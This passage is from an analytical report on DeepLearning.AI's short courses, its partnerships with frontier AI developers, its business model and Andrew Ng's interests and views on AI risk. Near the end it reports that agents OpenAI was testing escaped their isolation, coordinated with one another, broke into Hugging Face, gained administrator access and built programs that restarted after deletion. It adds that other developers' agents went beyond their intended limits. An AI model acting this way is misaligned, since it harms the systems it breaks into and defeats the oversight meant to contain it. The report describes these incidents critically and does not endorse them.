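Equal scores give a 50 percent chance, and a lead of two points gives about 88 percent. Developers then adjust the original model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behavior. Learners in the course do this with Llama 2, which Google could use because Meta had published the weights. RLHF can make a model more helpful and less offensive, but it rewards whatever people prefer, so the model learns to sound confident if people prefer confident wrong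 answers to hesitant correct ones.

Most of the safety courses add protection around the model without changing it. Meta's Llama 2 and 3 course includes Llama Guard, a model that classifies prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. *Red Teaming LLM Applications*, made with the testing company Giskard, teaches developers to attack their own applications to find weaknesses before someone else does. *Safe and reliable AI via guardrails*, made with GuardrailsAI, adds automatic checks to an application before its release. *Governing AI Agents*, from late 2025, covers how agents handle a company's data. In *Building Coding Agents with Tool Execution*, agents run their code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the developer's systems.

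In these courses, "safety" mostly means that a product works reliably, protects data and doesn't harm its users or owner. None of the descriptions in *AI Courses* mentions loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and people cannot stop them, or catastrophic misuse, such as using AI to help make a biological weapon. The descriptions are only a sentence or two long, so individual lessons may touch on these risks. Later versions of Llama Guard, for instance, have a category for weapons of mass destruction. But DeepLearning.AI does not offer a short course about either risk.

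This focus is defensible because most learners build applications on models that other companies trained, and they can't change how those companies test or release them. They can check outputs, limit permissions and protect customers' data. The focus is harder to defend in the agent courses, because their learners decide what an agent can access, how long it works alone and whether a person approves its actions. Those decisions also affect how easily people can stop an agent that misbehaves, so a lesson on loss of control would be relevant.

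### Which frontier developers make the most courses

In late July 2026, Google had by far the most short courses of the four main frontier developers (see table). Six of its ten courses date from before August 2025, and the four newer ones teach its tools or standards.

| Developer | Short courses | First | Most recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 10 | 2023 | *Build and Train an LLM with JAX* (2026) |
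| OpenAI | 4 | April 2023 | *Reasoning with o1* (December 2024) |
| Anthropic | 4 | Early 2025 | *Agent Skills with Anthropic* (January 2026) |
| Meta | 4, one shared with Lamini | Early 2024 | *Building with Llama 4* (mid-2025) |

OpenAI appears to have made no new short course between December 2024 and July 2026. Its last two were *Reasoning with o1* and *Collaborative Writing and Coding with OpenAI Canvas*, which covers a ChatGPT feature for editing text and code. The catalogue doesn't list every partner, so OpenAI staff could have helped with a later course, but no newer title or description mentions the company.

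Anthropic started almost two years after OpenAI and matched OpenAI's number of courses in about a year. In its end-of-year message, *Thank You for Learning With Us This Year* (2025), DeepLearning.AI named three short courses as examples of its recent work, and two of them were Anthropic's. OpenAI still teaches developers, but through its own Academy, where *Codex Bootcamp* (2026) scheduled live classes on OpenAI's coding agent from September 2026.

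## What do the partnerships show about ties to frontier developers?

Frontier developers help make only about a fifth of the short courses, but DeepLearning.AI puts their names first when it sells the courses. In two letters in The Batch, written almost exactly two years apart, Ng explained how the company keeps partners from deciding what it teaches.

### Ng's account of the partnerships

The earlier letter, *The World Needs High-Quality AI Education More Than Ever*, appeared in The Batch in the first week of July 2024. Ng wrote that quite a few companies had offered to pay DeepLearning.AI to teach a course with them, and that it had always refused. He also described withdrawing some paid material earlier that year. The material was profitable, but he thought it was too weak to recommend to friends or family.

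In the later letter, *How We Decide What Courses to Teach*, published on July 3, Ng (2026) wrote that "we have never accepted payment from any partner to create a course". Both letters give the same order of priority: "Learners first, Partners second, Ourselves last." Ng says the company tells partners about this order before they start work. To choose topics, the company consults experts in companies and universities and uses its team's experience and data on each tool's popularity and performance. Then it looks for a partner who knows the topic.

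The statement about payment is credible, although DeepLearning.AI is a private company and outsiders can't inspect its accounts. Dozens of partners know whether they paid, and any of them could contradict Ng. The claim that learners come first is harder to check, because choosing topics takes judgment. The method also favors products that already have many users, even if their makers ask for nothing, and some of the experts it relies on presumably work for the companies that sell those products.

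In 2024, Ng wrote that he studied a dashboard of learners' ratings every week and that an LLM flagged important problems in their reviews. These checks did not lead the company to correct the first course's mistaken advice on delimiters and prompt injection. Beginners can judge whether a lesson is clear, but they have little reason to doubt what it teaches about security. The mistake made LLM applications look easier to protect than they were, which suits a company that sells access to a model. Still, neglect is the more likely reason the advice wasn't corrected, since DeepLearning.AI leaves many old lessons unchanged.

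### Does a course on one product teach a general skill?

Ng compares the courses to driving lessons. A learner needs some car to practice in, but "the skill is driving, not the car". By this argument, a course on one company's framework prepares people to use any framework, and a course on prompting helps them prompt any model.

The argument is hardest to apply to courses named after a single product. Joe (2025), in *휴먼의 'AI 학습'은 이렇게 #2*, a Korean guide to the catalogue, lists several, including courses on Claude Code, OpenAI's Canvas, Google's Agent Development Kit, and the coding tools Windsurf and Replit. How much a learner can reuse differs a good deal between them:

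| Course | What carries over to other products | What mostly doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| *MCP: Build Rich-Context AI Apps with Anthropic* | The protocol itself, because it is an open standard | Details of Claude Desktop |
| *Claude Code: A Highly Agentic Coding Assistant* | Setting clear tasks, planning, and reviewing the agent's work | Commands and settings |
| *LangChain for LLM Application Development* | The idea of linking model calls, and how an agent chooses steps | LangChain's ready-made parts |
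| *Collaborative Writing and Coding with OpenAI Canvas* | Revising text or code with a model | The controls of one ChatGPT feature |

Ng's claim about prompting is also too broad. Clear instructions help with almost any model, but OpenAI's courses gave different prompting advice for GPT-3.5 and o1.

The partner benefits even when the skill taught is general. A developer who has practiced only with Claude Code could learn a rival tool in a day or two but may never do so. Ng acknowledges some of this benefit in his letter, writing that technically deep courses help partners attract a larger audience. This is probably why companies let senior engineers spend time on lessons that bring in no fees.

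Learners could test the driving argument more easily if more courses taught the same task with two competing products. They could see which steps stay the same and compare results and costs. But a partner has little reason to make such a course, and most of the catalogue depends on partners.

### How DeepLearning.AI makes money

DeepLearning.AI earns money from learners, employers and Coursera. Since October 2025, it has sold a Pro membership that adds labs and certificates to the free videos. According to *Types of Membership*, a post on the company's forum, Pro members also get courses by Ng outside the free tier. *DeepLearning.AI Membership* lists a 20 percent discount for people who pay for a year.

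*Give your team AI skills you can trust* lists the Team plan at $25 per person a month, billed annually, for groups of 10 to 100. A group of 10 therefore pays $3,000 a year, and a group of 100 pays $30,000. Larger customers can buy an Enterprise plan with their own branded portal, custom training, and return-on-investment reports.

Partners help DeepLearning.AI make these sales even if they pay nothing. The membership page advertises learning prompting from OpenAI's experts and building applications with Anthropic's protocol. In the paid labs, people often practice on the partner's product. If OpenAI or Anthropic stopped cooperating, DeepLearning.AI would lose expert teachers and one of its best selling points. A partner could use this dependence to influence a course without offering money, though there is no public evidence that one has.

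DeepLearning.AI's income from Coursera depends on a contract between two companies that Ng helped to found. He also chairs Coursera's board. Coursera's *Online Course Hosting & Platform Services Agreement* took effect in October 2020. When someone buys a certificate for a DeepLearning.AI course, DeepLearning.AI receives 25 percent of net sales revenue as a license fee and another 25 percent for services such as answering learners' questions and promoting the courses. Coursera keeps the other half. Net revenue is what remains after refunds, taxes, and certain costs such as online advertising and unusually heavy use of Jupyter notebooks.

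The agreement requires DeepLearning.AI to promote its own courses and Coursera as a whole on social media, in newsletters and at events. Coursera can remove "inappropriate advertising content (as opposed to content with a direct pedagogical purpose)". That rule gives learners some protection from courses that are really advertisements, but Coursera, which enforces it, also earns half of the net revenue from each sale.

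Once a lesson is public on Coursera, DeepLearning.AI has to leave it there for at least three years, which is a long time for a course about a particular model or tool. It can then ask for removal with 60 days' notice, and Coursera can keep the lesson available to some existing users for up to a year after the notice. These terms date from before the first short course, and the two companies may have changed them since.

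Ng's statement about payment covers only money that partners give for creating a course. Partners could still provide free use of their APIs in the labs or sponsor an event. DeepLearning.AI also has close ties to AI companies outside the courses, as its New York conference, AI Dev NYC, shows. Each ticket for the event on November 30 and December 1, 2026 came with over $850 in free credits, plans and trials from 13 tools, including Neo4j, which has also made short courses. The Batch's *Halloween 2026* (2026) advertised speakers from OpenAI and Hugging Face. It is unclear from the advertisements whether any of these companies paid to take part, but the free credits at least help the tool makers reach possible customers.

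### Ng's other interests

Ng has sat on Amazon's board since 2024. He disclosed this in his July 2026 letter, where he listed Amazon among the companies that help make courses. He also said that DeepLearning.AI always tries to disclose any additional relationship with a partner.

The disclosure leaves out Amazon's investment in Anthropic, another company in the same list. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion, according to *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic’s IPO*, an issue of The Batch. Amazon's shareholders therefore gain if more developers build with Claude, and Ng has a duty to those shareholders as a director. One of Anthropic's short courses would make a tiny difference to a company of that size, but Ng could have mentioned the investment in the same sentence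 as his board seat.

The catalogue does not suggest that he favors Amazon. DeepLearning.AI dropped both of its Amazon courses while he was on the board.

A more direct conflict involves LandingAI, a company that Ng founded. It makes software that extracts information from images and documents, and it helped make the short course *Document AI: From OCR to Agentic Doc Extraction*. Ng has a personal interest in LandingAI's success, whereas he can present himself as an intermediary between learners and a vendor like OpenAI or Google. The lessons may be just as good, but clear disclosure matters most when the partner is his own company.

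Ng's promise was tested again when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, after reports about his personal conduct. Ng wrote in The Batch that Huang had made "serious mistakes" but was "a hero of the AI world". He told readers that Huang had provided resources to Ng's teams at Stanford and Google years earlier, and that Ng had written a tribute to Huang for TIME. He did not mention that Nvidia is a DeepLearning.AI partner.

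Strictly speaking, Ng kept his promise, because he made it in a letter about courses and was now writing about a person he admired. He had also been open about their history, which probably explains the praise better than one short course does. Still, the business connection was larger than that course. According to the same issue, Nvidia had acquired Hugging Face, one of the catalogue's biggest contributors. Ng could easily have added a sentence about the partnership.

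The news report below the letter included unfavorable details about Nvidia, describing Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset and the investigations into whether restricted chips had reached China. But it ended with an editorial comment that US limits on chip exports were ineffective and counterproductive, which is close to Nvidia's position. The Batch had expressed a similar view long before Nvidia joined the short-course catalogue. In July 2024, *OpenAI Blocks China, Tests for Human-Level Models, Music Industry Sues AI Startups* argued that efforts to restrict US AI technology "can go only so far". The partnership is therefore unlikely to have produced this opinion.

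### Do the ties shape Ng's views on AI risk?

Ng is one of the best-known critics of the idea that AI could cause human extinction. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, September 2026) reports that he regards the warnings as publicity meant to shape regulation, and that he told a US Senate forum the same thing in 2023.

He gave his reasons in The Batch on September 18, 2026. He saw no increase in extinction risk over the previous few months. He thought the biggest change was in cybersecurity, because agents can try attacks tirelessly and combine several weaknesses in one system. He expected defenders to have the advantage in the long run, since they know more about their own systems and can fix the bugs they find. He accepted that today's agents are unpredictable but regarded this as an engineering problem.

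Ng also opposed a pause in AI development. He argued that rival countries would not slow down, and that a ten-year pause would delay safety fixes by about ten years because engineers have to find problems in practice before they can fix them. The second argument assumes that safety research depends on building more capable systems. If researchers could keep studying existing models during a pause, much of that research would continue and the delay would be shorter.

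In the letter, Ng also criticized OpenAI, one of the partners. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Ng blamed OpenAI's "buggy sandboxing and monitoring processes" and objected to AI companies that disclaim responsibility by blaming their agents. He compared an agent to a hammer, saying that if someone misses the nail and dents the wall, the person is at fault.

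But Ng's account of the incident was too reassuring. Some publications had emphasized that 1,200 agents were involved, and he replied that his laptop was running about 1,300 processes as he wrote. This is a poor comparison, because ordinary laptop processes do not organize themselves to break into another company. The Batch's Halloween issue, six weeks later, reported that the agents were supposed to be isolated from each other but posted more than 70,000 messages and files and assigned each other work. About 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, where they gained administrator-level access and built programs that restarted after someone deleted them.

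The Halloween issue also reported that agents tested by Anthropic, Google and Meta had gone beyond what their developers intended. It therefore included unflattering coverage of all four frontier developers in the catalogue, while also advertising a talk by an OpenAI employee. The partnerships have not stopped Ng or his newsletter from criticizing partners, and OpenAI has continued to cooperate despite the criticism.

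A different concern is that Ng's businesses benefit when people are optimistic about AI and face few limits on using it. DeepLearning.AI sells training to people who build with AI, and AI Fund, the investment firm he leads, raised $190 million in 2025 for a new fund to build AI start-ups. Strict rules on agents or open-weight models would probably make both businesses harder to run. Ng has made a similar argument about other companies. Huxiu's *吴恩达：AI改变的是任务而非岗位，技能错位才是年轻人就业难题* (2026) summarizes an interview in which he said that some leading AI companies emphasize risk to win regulations that favor established firms. Huxiu cautioned that this was his personal position, not an industry consensus.

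Financial interests are a reason to check an argument carefully, whether it comes from Ng or a frontier developer, but they don't determine whether it is right. Ng's businesses are also unlikely to be the source of his view, because he compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars in 2015, two years before he started leading DeepLearning.AI. They may, however, give him less reason to reconsider it.

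Some of Ng's most important partners publicly disagree with him about the dangers of AI. In May 2023, a month after the first short course came out, the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has continued to warn about advanced AI. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* makes the opposite criticism of him to Ng's, arguing that Anthropic has pushed too little for regulation and has helped to weaken bills. If that is right, Ng's theory that such companies stress danger to obtain favorable rules only partly fits Anthropic, because a company can also try to weaken the rules that would apply to it.

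These disagreements help explain why DeepLearning.AI has no short course on loss of control or catastrophic misuse. If the frontier developers' public concerns had determined the curriculum, at least one of the 18 courses by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might have been about these risks. The gap more likely reflects Ng's view that these risks are overhyped, together with learners' demand for practical skills. The partners may also prefer to use an hour of teaching to introduce a product.

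### Developers now teach directly

In 2023, DeepLearning.AI could offer OpenAI an experienced teacher with a large audience of developers, which OpenAI lacked. Frontier developers have since built their own ways to reach learners. Anthropic had 22 courses on Coursera by October 2026, compared with four short courses at DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI teaches through its Academy, and Google teaches through its own training site, Google Skills, and through Coursera courses such as Google AI Essentials.

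A developer that teaches directly can update a lesson on the day its product changes and keep control of the content. But learners lose an outside company that could, in principle, reject a lesson that is mainly marketing. DeepLearning.AI can still offer courses from competing vendors in one place, along with Ng's judgment about which are worth taking. Its editorial independence is more valuable than it was in 2023 because learners can now get a vendor's account of its product directly from the vendor.

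Ng has an interest in the direct route too, through Coursera. In July 2026, Coursera agreed to invest $100 million for a third of his new company, LearnVector (Dina, 2026, *Coursera backs Andrew Ng's new AI startup with $100m*). Ng is its chief executive, and the company plans to show products by early 2027. It intends to teach people one to one with AI and to work with Coursera's existing library, which includes courses by DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic and Google. If that works, an AI tutor could choose which lessons from each company a learner sees, and LearnVector would face the same question about whose interests come first.
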